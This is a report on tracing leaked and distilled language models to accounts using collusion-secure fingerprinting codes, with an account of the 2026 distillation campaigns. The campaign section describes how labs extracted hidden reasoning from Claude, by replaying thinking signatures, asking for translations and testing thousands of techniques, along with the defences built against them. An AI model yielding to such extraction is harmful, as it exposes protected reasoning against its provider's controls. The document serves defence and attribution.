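# Tracing leaked and distilled AI models to accounts with collusion-secure fingerprinting codes

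## What it means to trace a copied model

Collusion-secure fingerprinting is a way to find out who leaked a digital work. The distributor hides a different string of symbols in each recipient's copy, choosing the strings so that if several recipients merge their copies into a new one, the distributor can still identify at least one of them. Cryptographers developed these codes in the 1990s for software, documents and images. Companies that sell access to large AI models now have a related problem, because rivals copy their models and the companies want to know which customer accounts the rivals used. Whether the codes can help depends on whether the copier took the model itself or only its answers.

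### Weights, tokens and answers

A language model writes text one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-4's list has about 100,000 of them, and Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, give the example of "watermarking", which consists of the tokens "water", "mark" and "ing". At each step the model computes a probability for every token on the list, given everything written so far. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text of m tokens as a product:

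p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₘ | x₁ … xₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. The software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it and repeats. It can also take the most likely token every time. The random draw matters for tracing because a provider can use a secret key to choose among tokens that would serve about equally well. Over a long text, these choices form a pattern that the holder of the key can test for.

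The model computes the probabilities using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. California's law on the largest models, as reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, defines weights in much the same way. Anyone with the weights file can run the model on their own machines. Ordinary customers of a closed model never receive that file. They send prompts to the company's servers through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) and get text back. Each request arrives under an account, meaning a customer login or an API key, and one operator may hold thousands of accounts. The provider is the company that runs the model and would do the tracing.

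A developer can copy much of what a model can do using only its text outputs. In distillation, the developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the procedure. The developer picks a set of prompts and collects the teacher's answer T(q) to each prompt q, which gives a training set of pairs (q, T(q)). Fine-tuning then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more probable, turning the starting model S⁽⁰⁾ into S⁽¹⁾. The developer or someone else may then train the student further, and an outside auditor sees only the final version.

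Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic noted in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). But providers' terms now forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing one. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses "adversarial distillation" to mean the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to build or improve another.

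### Leaked weights and distilled models

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The news site The Decoder reported that the files also appeared on the message board 4chan and that early testers found the model surprisingly good. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, then wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model, according to VentureBeat. The leaked version was quantised, meaning its weights had less numerical precision than the originals, and it carried a watermark.

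Mistral's model leaked as a file, without anyone having to query the company's servers. When weights leak this way, the investigator wants to know who held the copy that got out, so the suspects are everyone who held one. They may be a handful of early-access customers, but they need not be customers at all. Xu and colleagues name employees with access to the weights and outside cyberattacks as the two main ways a private model leaks. An attacker who steals the file from the provider's own machines takes a copy that no customer ever had, so the provider can trace it only if it has marked its internal copies as well as its customers' copies.

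Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's responses, so nobody has to take the teacher's files. OpenAI stressed that the operators of a campaign it stopped in the summer of 2026 got what they wanted through the way they questioned the model, without breaking its encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. The resulting student has its own weights, which may have started out in another company's model of a different size and design. For that reason, Jang and colleagues separate two kinds of provenance research. One tests whether a model's parameters descend from another model's, as they do after fine-tuning or quantisation. The other tries to identify the teacher whose responses a student learned from. An investigator tracing a distilled model needs the second kind, because comparing weights cannot identify the teacher.

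The cases can also overlap. Someone with leaked weights can generate answers on private machines and distil a model from those answers, which leaves no querying account for even the best tracing to find.

### Three findings

A provider that suspects a rival's new model was copied from its own may want to establish that copying occurred, which operator did it, or which account received the answers used to make the copy. Each is harder to establish than the one before, and evidence for an earlier finding often does not support a later one.

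To show that one model copied another, an auditor has to tell possible teachers apart. Jang and colleagues have the auditor give the same prompts to the suspect and to every model in a pool of candidate teachers, compare the texts, and either pick a teacher or abstain. Abstaining means only that the present evidence supports no candidate, so it does not clear any of them. If the pool contains successive releases of one model, or models that have learned from each other, their texts may be too alike to identify the exact teacher. Even a correct answer identifies only the teacher, not the account used to copy it. The teacher's habits of phrasing are the same for every customer, so the student could have picked them up through any account.

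An operator is the person or organisation behind the queries. So far, providers have identified operators using evidence from outside the suspect model. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and similar traces to tie distillation campaigns to three Chinese laboratories. Such a finding can be correct even if the investigator is wrong about some of the accounts. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the 2026 distillation activity it found to people working for the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but left open whether all of the activity was related.

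Tracing a copied model to an account takes finer evidence than identifying its teacher. The copy must differ in some way depending on which account received the teacher's answers. Since the teacher does not naturally write differently for each customer, the provider must build that difference into the answers beforehand. Identifying an account also takes more information. Picking out one teacher among eight takes three bits, or three yes-or-no answers. Picking out one of ChatGPT's 180 million monthly users, a figure cited by Cohen and colleagues, takes 28 bits, before any allowance for errors or for accounts that work together.

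A provider's logs can show that an account sent many suspicious prompts, but not that anyone trained a model on the replies. Finding a mark unique to that account in a rival's model would connect the account to the model. It would not necessarily identify whoever trained the model, because accounts often belong to intermediaries. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) mention third-party services that automatically obscure data about their users.

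### Watermarks, fingerprints and coalitions

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the holder of a secret key can test for. In text, it is a statistical regularity in the choice of words. In a model, it can be in the weights or in a trained response to a secret prompt. Cohen and colleagues list the requirements for a useful text watermark. The test must not flag text from elsewhere, must flag the model's verbatim output, and should still flag that output after someone has edited it. The watermark should also not noticeably reduce the quality of the text. The strictest form of this last requirement is undetectability, which means that nobody without the key can tell marked output from unmarked.

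Most early text watermarks were zero-bit, meaning that a test could show only whether the mark was present. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, called its payload, which could be an account number. If the payload is different for each recipient, the watermark is a fingerprint. The word has a second meaning in the literature on language models, where Xu and colleagues use "model fingerprinting" for any method of verifying a model's identity or provenance, including methods that add no mark and rely on peculiarities the model already has. Those peculiarities can help an owner prove that a stolen model is theirs, but they can't be used to identify which recipient passed it on, because every copy has them.

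Fingerprinting to tell recipients apart is older. Dan Boneh and James Shaw's *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data*, first presented in 1995, describes it as marking each copy uniquely and registering it, so that the distributor can trace an unauthorised copy to its user. The paper also explains that two users can compare their copies, locate the fingerprint from the differences, and change it.

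*Digital Fingerprinting Codes* (Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky, 2003) defines this problem precisely. Each of n users receives a codeword, a string of symbols hidden in that user's copy. A coalition is a group of up to c users who combine their copies to make a new one. Under the marking assumption, they can alter the codeword only at positions where their copies differ. The method of generating codewords is public, but the key is secret. From the new copy, the distributor must identify at least one member of the coalition, with only a small probability of naming an innocent user. No scheme can guarantee identifying more than one member because, as Cohen and colleagues observe, a coalition can always release one member's copy unaltered, and that copy contains no evidence of who the others are.

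### The five steps, and the film screener

The standard illustration is a film that a distributor sends to reviewers before its release, with one letter of each reviewer's codeword hidden in each of several scenes. Colluding reviewers can splice together scenes from their various copies, and the code has to expose one of them anyway. Any scheme of this sort, for films or for models, goes through the same five steps:

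1. The distributor assigns each recipient a codeword and keeps a record of who has which.
2. The distributor embeds the codeword in what that recipient gets.
3. The codeword survives the copying.
4. The distributor reads the codeword, or what remains of it, from the suspect copy.
5. On the strength of that reading, the distributor accuses one or more recipients, or accuses nobody.

A fingerprinting code in the mathematical sense covers only the first and last of these steps. Cohen and colleagues define it as a pair of algorithms, one that generates a secret tracing key and a table with a row of bits for each user, and one that does the tracing. Watermarking handles the steps in between. The designer of the code can allow for a fixed share of positions to become unreadable during those steps, but if more are lost, the code's guarantee no longer holds.

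Hollywood used a simple version in the winter of 2003–04. Film studios send awards voters advance copies known as screeners, and that season voters of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences had to sign an agreement not to share them. The agreement also let the studios encode each copy so that they could trace it to its recipient, according to The Vindicator's *Officials expel Academy member after 'screener' copies were shared*. TV Technology's *Oscar screener of top movie found on Internet* puts the number of eligible voters at 5,803, so 13 bits would have been enough to identify each one. When films began to appear online, forensic analysts found a watermark that identified the individual tape. Most of the films had gone to one voter, the actor Carmine Caridi, according to the FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004). The Academy expelled a member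 over the affair, and a court ordered Caridi to pay $300,000, the statutory maximum for two films, according to Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004).

The watermark identified only the recipient, Caridi. Investigators had to look into his dealings to learn that he had been supplying about 60 screeners a year to Russell William Sprague, a man in Illinois. Agents seized hundreds of screeners and duplicating equipment at Sprague's home. Similarly, tracing a copied model may identify only an account that resells access, and not the distiller who used it. The watermark also did not stop the copying. Watermarks help studios find the source of a leak but do not prevent piracy (Los Angeles Times, 2005).

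The third step gave the studios little trouble, because a pirate who copies the film also copies the mark in the picture. The mark survived the conversion from tape to digital file. Leaked weights are similar. Quantisation makes the numbers less precise, much as a poor transfer makes an image less sharp, but the leaked file is still a version of the recipient's file, so a mark in the weights may survive.

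A distilled model differs from the screener at this third step. The developer uses each answer to adjust the student's weights slightly, then releases the student without the answers. A closer film parallel is a director who watches a marked screener many times and then shoots a new picture in the same style. A codeword survives only if training passes on the small bias that the watermark put into the teacher's choice of tokens, along with the knowledge and skill the developer wanted. The marked answers may also be a small part of the training data, mixed with answers that went to other accounts and text from other sources, and later rounds of training can weaken any bias the student acquired.

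This changes what the investigator can do at the fourth step. The studios' analysts had the pirated film and could look for the mark in the scenes where they had put it. A provider that suspects a model was distilled from its own must look for traces of the codeword in new text that the student generates (a black-box audit) or, if the weights are public, in the probabilities that the student assigns to tokens (an open-weight audit).

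## The accounts behind distillation campaigns and what provider logs show

A provider choosing a fingerprinting code needs to know how many accounts a distiller is likely to use and who holds them. Most of the public evidence comes from disclosures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. Both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, and they have described their logs but not released them.

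### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated more than 13 million of them, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. The average across all accounts was roughly 700 exchanges, which might not look odd for a single busy customer.

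The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories, including the original three. Anthropic gave volumes for five of them:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
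| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not stated |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account.

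Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June, when it counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two totals can't be added together. Growth in traffic could explain the difference between them, since about 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July would be enough, and that is below the reported peak. Anthropic may also have attributed more accounts to Alibaba after June.

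On 8 September, the NSA, FBI and CISA named six companies in a joint advisory. The list in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* includes StepFun, which Anthropic's September report does not accuse, and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies dated the campaigns, which they said also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok models, to at least late 2024. A distiller may therefore train one student model on text from several providers, each of which can fingerprint only its own share.

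Much of this activity targeted the models' reasoning. Before answering a hard question, a current model writes a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Providers usually hide the trace from customers or show only a summary, because a student model can learn more from the trace than from the answer alone. Anthropic's system returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets its servers look up the hidden trace later in the conversation. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and induced Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another laboratory tested over 12,000 extraction techniques, one per request, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

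The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September also targeted hidden reasoning, and the earliest activity the company had seen dated from the first week of July. To trace that reasoning into a student model, the provider would have to fingerprint the reasoning text as well as the final answers.

### Who holds the accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Laboratories in China usually get access through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, then resell access. Anthropic reported in February that one such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

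Alibaba's first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. After Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. Some of its accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. So if each account had its own codeword, the same codeword could turn up in models from competing laboratories.

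In fingerprinting terms, a laboratory that merges the replies from such a pool of accounts into one training set is a coalition of thousands, and larger coalitions require longer codes. The accounts are also disposable. The provider may have banned all of them by the time the student model appears, and the names on file were false. A code can guarantee only that the provider identifies one member of the coalition, which would give it a lead but rarely reveal who was responsible.

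Other accounts belong to people who have nothing to do with distillation. Proxy services use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a codeword could lead to a company whose key was stolen. Some services also secretly save their users' exchanges with Claude and sell the transcripts. Anthropic found such purchased transcripts in SenseTime's distillation pipeline. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, and Anthropic inferred that MiniMax set it up to collect exchanges for training.

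Moonshot also used prompts from its own customers. It silently forwarded their requests to Claude, displayed the replies as the work of its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations and coding sessions to Claude, though apparently without showing them Claude's replies. Because these prompts came from people doing real tasks, they would tend to look more like ordinary traffic than prompts written for distillation would.

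### From accounts to a laboratory

To attribute a campaign, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together and then who is behind them. Traffic patterns are most useful for grouping the accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all concentrated on the same narrow skill, suggest that somebody is collecting training data. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, spreading requests over many accounts to get more of them through and avoid detection.

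A shared payment card can show that one party controls two accounts, but that party may be a reseller with many clients. Anthropic identified the laboratories using IP addresses, signs of shared computing infrastructure and request metadata, such as when a prompt was sent and by what software. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the laboratory's published product plans. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

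Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attributions in both February and September, but neither disclosure gave a probability of error. The designer of a fingerprinting code, by contrast, chooses a maximum false accusation rate in advance. Anthropic's evidence seems strong where several independent traces point to the same laboratory, especially if some lead to named employees, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the match.

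OpenAI was more cautious, calling the activity only "consistent with" adversarial distillation. CyberScoop noted that the company offered no hard evidence linking the core cluster to Moonshot. The joint advisory also names Moonshot, which gives some support to both companies' accounts. But the advisory may not be independent of them, because Anthropic had been sharing technical indicators with the authorities since at least February.

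### The defences of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. This figure is based on the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which the company put at 10 to 100 times lower than before, as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The estimate is the company's own and cannot include extraction that it failed to notice. It also does not mean that distillers lost 90 percent of the ordinary answers they were collecting.

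The journalist 许 (2026) described Anthropic's defences against distillation in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation with certain new Claude models, which had been a common way to extract the models' hidden reasoning. Older models cannot read the newer models' reasoning traces. A two-stage classifier, a program trained to recognise extraction attempts, blocks requests such as those asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

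These measures also affect ordinary developers. Some had to rewrite software that relied on editing a conversation's history. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless request in a thousand, but a developer who sends 100,000 harmless requests could still have close to 100 of them blocked, and would pay for them. Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and gave up what it called meaningful revenue. 许 also reported Anthropic's warning that distillers will move to less protected models if other providers do not take similar steps.

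OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In the company's internal tests, the average success rate of reasoning extraction fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI was also banning whole networks of linked accounts, thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

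Banning accounts by association can affect people who merely resemble distillers. Earlier in November, social media users complained about a wave of OpenAI account closures. Many of those affected had resold or shared access, but some said nobody else had used their accounts, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). OpenAI had not commented at the time, so it is unclear whether the closures were related to distillation or how many were mistakes.

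Protecting the reasoning makes distillation less effective but does not stop it. In an Anthropic experiment, a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8 percent. Distillers can still collect the summaries and final answers, so a provider that wants to trace the student would need to put its fingerprint in that visible text.

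### Forward and backward tracing

In all of these investigations, the investigator starts with suspicious requests, finds related accounts and looks for the organisation behind them. This does not require a copied model, so it can succeed before one exists, as it did with MiniMax. With a fingerprint, the investigator would instead start with a finished model, recover part of a codeword from it and look up the account that had received the matching text.

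Provider logs end when the provider sends the text out, so they don't show what the recipient did with it, which is where a fingerprint would be most useful. The recipient may have thrown the text away, filtered out most of it, used it in an experiment that failed or trained a released model on it. Anthropic states that Alibaba used Claude's transcripts to improve Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it established that the text reached those models. If a laboratory harvests replies in May and releases a better model in July, the timing is grounds for suspicion, but other new data, more computing power or better methods could also explain the improvement.

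Provider logs sometimes contain more than a distiller's requests for training data. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs, so the logs could include direct evidence that training took place. An investigator would still have to connect a particular run to the model that SenseTime later released.

The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much of the teacher's text a student imitated. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a rubric and fed the grades into reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for better outputs. Zhipu and Xiaomi also used Claude as a judge. Grades can improve a student greatly while giving it almost none of the teacher's wording, so little of a watermark in the choice of words would reach the student. Two campaigns with the same number of logged exchanges could therefore leave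 very different amounts of a fingerprint in the students they train.

Logs are even weaker evidence of how much the student model gained. In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models but called distillation "far from the only factor" in their progress. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions. A fingerprint would not settle that question either, because a detectable trace of an account's text can show that the text was in the training data, but not that it improved the model.

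Backward tracing could, however, reach accounts that forward tracing would miss. If a laboratory buys transcripts from a data vendor, the provider's logs may show only ordinary customers asking ordinary questions. The provider may also have no text to search. Anthropic's September report describes a separate case, involving biological research, in which a platform hid its requests behind a service with zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not keep the content. A fingerprint would be in the text wherever it went, and the provider could keep the table linking codewords to accounts without keeping the conversations.

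An investigator who recovered a codeword from a model would still need the provider's logs, because the codeword might point to just one of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's proxy network. Only payment records, timing and metadata could connect that account to the others and to whoever was using them.

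## How collusion-secure codes identify a copier

The simplest codeword is a serial number, which works as long as every copier acts alone. With four recipients, two bits are enough: 00, 01, 10 and 11. But if the recipients with 01 and 10 compare their copies, they will find that both bits differ, and they can then set each bit to either value. If they write 11, they incriminate the recipient with that codeword, who had no part in the copying.

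Longer serial numbers have the same weakness. Two random 28-bit numbers differ in about 14 places, so two colluders can choose from over 16,000 numbers. If ChatGPT's 180 million users each had a random 28-bit number, about two-thirds of those 16,000 would belong to innocent people.

### The marking assumption

A position is undetectable for a coalition if every member received the same symbol there, and detectable otherwise. Under the marking assumption, the coalition's copy must have the shared symbol at every undetectable position, but at a detectable position the colluders can write either symbol or make it unreadable. For example, colluders with the codewords 0110 and 0011 can change only the second and fourth symbols, so they can produce four readable words: 0010, 0011, 0110 and 0111.

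This assumption is reasonable for a film, because colluders can find the marks only by comparing copies. If a scene is identical in all of their copies, they can't tell whether it contains a mark. The assumption fails for a distilled model, because training can blur any position, even one where the colluders' copies are identical.

Researchers have studied four versions of the assumption, which differ in whether colluders can write symbols that none of them received and whether they can make a position unreadable. Barg and colleagues proved that all four are equivalent for a binary code. Colluders who find a difference in a binary position already have both symbols, and the distributor can treat an unreadable symbol as a 0.

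Even under this assumption, no binary code can identify a colluder with certainty. Suppose that each bit of a pirated copy is the majority vote of the bits held by users A, B and C. Any two of them could have made that copy without the third, because wherever two users agree, their shared bit is also the majority. The distributor therefore can't be sure that any particular one of the three took part. *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, by Peikert, shelat and Smith, attributes this argument to Boneh and Shaw.

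So the distributor has to accept a small probability of error. The distributor also needs a secret, because colluders who know every user's codeword can work out which words would incriminate someone else. In Barg and colleagues' scheme, the distributor chooses the table of codewords at random from a large family and keeps the choice secret. They proved that the error probability can fall exponentially with the length of the codewords only if the number of possible tables grows exponentially too.

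### The Boneh–Shaw code

The basic code in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* is easiest to understand with four users and blocks of three bits:

| User | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

Only user 1 has 1s in block 1, and only user 4 has 0s in block 3. Only user 2 has different bits in blocks 1 and 2, and only user 3 has different bits in blocks 2 and 3.

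Suppose users 1 and 3 collude. Their copies agree in block 3, so they have to leave 111 there, but they can write anything in the other six positions. If the bits were in the order shown, they could write 000 in block 1 and 111 in block 2, which would give their copy user 2's codeword.

To prevent this, the distributor shuffles the nine positions before marking the copies, using the same secret permutation for everyone. Users 1 and 3 still find six positions where their copies differ, but they no longer know which three belong to block 1. They have to guess those three to reproduce user 2's codeword, with a 1 in 20 chance of being right.

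When a pirated copy turns up, the distributor undoes the shuffle and counts the 1s in each block. A single 1 in block 1 proves that user 1 took part, because all the other users have 0s there and could not have changed them. In the same way, a 0 in block 3 proves that user 4 took part.

The evidence against users 2 and 3 is statistical. If user 2 is innocent, the colluders can't tell the positions in block 1 from those in block 2, so any 1s they write in those six positions should be split about equally between the two blocks. A large difference between the number of 1s in blocks 1 and 2 suggests that user 2 is guilty, and a large difference between blocks 2 and 3 suggests that user 3 is.

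The colluders can't avoid all of this evidence. If they expose neither user 1 nor user 4, the count must be zero in block 1 and three in block 3, so it has to rise somewhere in between. Users 2 and 3, for instance, can change only block 2. If they leave no 1s or one 1 there, the steeper rise is between blocks 2 and 3, which points to user 3. If they leave two or three, it points to user 2. Users 1 and 4 can change every position, because their copies differ everywhere. But to escape certain exposure they must write 000 in block 1 and 111 in block 3. They don't know where either block is, so their chance of doing that is at most one in 42.

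Blocks of three are too short to protect innocent users, though. If users 1 and 3 write two 1s in their six detectable positions, the chance that both land in block 2 is one in five. The counts of 1s in the three blocks are then 0, 2 and 3, and a distributor who looked for the steepest rise would accuse user 2, who is innocent.

Longer blocks make such accidents rare. Peikert and colleagues give 2c² ln(2c/ε) bits as a sufficient block length for c + 1 users and an error probability of ε. For four users and an error probability of one in a thousand, that is 157 bits per block, or 471 bits in all, compared with the two bits that would be enough without collusion.

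### Many users

The length of this basic code grows with the cube of the number of users, so a million users would need codewords of more than 10¹⁹ bits. Boneh and Shaw avoided this by using a small version of the code as an alphabet. Each user gets a random string of letters, and each letter is a codeword from the small code. The bits of these codewords are shuffled separately at each place in the string.

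The distributor reads one letter at each place in a pirated copy. Apart from rare errors, some colluder must have had that letter there. The distributor then looks for the user whose string matches the recovered one in the most places. Since c colluders together account for every place, at least one of them must match in at least 1/c of the places. According to Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, Boneh and Shaw took this method from a pay-television scheme by Chor and others, which has an alphabet of 4c letters. With that many letters, an innocent user matches by chance in about 1/(4c) of the places on average, a quarter of the minimum for the colluder who matches most.

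The combined code has a length of order c⁴ ln(1/ε) ln(n/ε) for n users and up to c colluders. Because the length grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, going from a thousand users to a million makes little difference. But doubling the number of colluders makes the code 16 times longer. Peikert and colleagues considered such lengths impractical on the internet, where a coalition might have 100 members or more. They also proved that changing the block length cannot make the basic code substantially shorter without making it insecure.

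Comparing the recovered string with every user's codeword also takes time. Barg and colleagues built codes that let a distributor trace a copier much faster, because the work grows as a power of the codeword's length, which can be far smaller than the number of users.

### Tardos's code

In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos found a much shorter code by choosing every bit at random. The version below uses a later, symmetric scoring method, which *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) credits to Škorić and others.

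1. The distributor decides how many colluders, c, the code must withstand, and sets the codeword length m accordingly.
2. For each position, the distributor draws a secret bias p between 0 and 1. To do so, the distributor picks an angle r at random between 0 and 90 degrees, leaving out a sliver at each end, and sets p = sin² r.
3. For each user and each position, the distributor writes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise.
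4. When a pirated copy turns up, the distributor reads its codeword and gives every user a score at every position.
5. The distributor adds up each user's scores and accuses everyone whose total exceeds a threshold Z.

The score at a position depends on the bias, the user's bit and the pirated bit:

| Pirated bit | User's bit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +√((1 − p)/p) |
| 1 | 0 | −√(p/(1 − p)) |
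| 0 | 0 | +√(p/(1 − p)) |
| 0 | 1 | −√((1 − p)/p) |

Agreeing with the pirated copy raises a user's score and disagreeing lowers it, by amounts that depend on how common the symbol is. At a position with a bias of 0.1, about one user in ten has a 1. If the pirated copy has a 1 there, each user with a 1 gains 3 points and everyone else loses a third of a point. The gain is large because the 1 must have come from someone in that tenth of the users. A pirated 0 at the same position is weak evidence, since nine users in ten have a 0, so a match would earn them only a third of a point.

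Suppose a code has five positions, users A and B collude, and user C is innocent. A and B both have a 1 in positions 1 and 3 and a 0 in position 4, so they have to leave those bits unchanged. They choose to write a 1 in positions 2 and 5, where their copies differ.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bias | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
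| Pirated copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| A (colluder) | 1: +3 | 0: −1 | 1: +0.33 | 0: +0.5 | 1: +0.5 | 3.33 |
| B (colluder) | 1: +3 | 1: +1 | 1: +0.33 | 0: +0.5 | 0: −2 | 2.83 |
| C (innocent) | 0: −0.33 | 1: +1 | 1: +0.33 | 0: +0.5 | 1: +0.5 | 2.00 |

All three users match the pirated copy in four of the five positions, so counting matches would not separate them. The colluders score higher because they share the rare 1 in position 1. However, five positions are far too few for an accusation, and C could easily have scored 2 by chance.

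The scoring is designed so that an innocent user's score averages zero. With a bias of 0.1 and a pirated 1, an innocent user gains 3 points a tenth of the time and loses a third of a point otherwise, which averages zero. The same is true for every other bias. The colluders can't change this average because they have never seen the innocent user's codeword and can match it only by chance. The score's variance is 1 per position, so over m positions an innocent user's total is typically within about √m of zero.

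The distributor draws each user's bits separately, so it is also easy to add users. A provider could give a new account a codeword without changing anyone else's, as long as it had planned for enough accounts when it set the code length.

### Why the length grows with the square of the coalition

*An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme Based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) notes that the colluders' average score is 2m/(πc). This average comes almost entirely from positions where all the colluders have the same bit and so have no choice about what to write. Blayer and Tassa's calculations show that where the colluders' bits differ, the coalition's expected total score, averaged over the possible biases, is close to zero whichever symbol they write. The sin² rule in step 2 is meant to achieve this. The rule also makes extreme biases common. About 41 percent of positions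 have a bias below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20 percent if all biases were equally likely.

Together, the c colluders score about 2m/π points however they behave. That is an average of 2m/(πc) each, so at least one of them must score that much or more. Innocent users' scores vary by about √m, so the average colluder stands out only if 2m/(πc) is several times √m. The code length m therefore has to grow with c².

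A rough calculation gives the size of the constant. If innocent scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that one exceeds the threshold Z is at most about e^(−Z²/2m). The distributor wants this to be no more than ε/n, so that the chance of accusing any of n innocent users stays below ε. Setting Z equal to the colluders' average score then gives

m = (π²/2) c² ln(n/ε) ≈ 4.93 c² ln(n/ε).

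Tardos's original proof needed a much longer code, with m = 100c² ln(1/ε), rounding the logarithm up, where ε is the probability of accusing one particular innocent user. To keep the probability of accusing any innocent user to at most ε, the distributor replaces ε with ε/n, which turns the logarithm into ln(n/ε). For a million users, ten colluders and a one-in-a-thousand chance of any false accusation, the code needs 210,000 bits.

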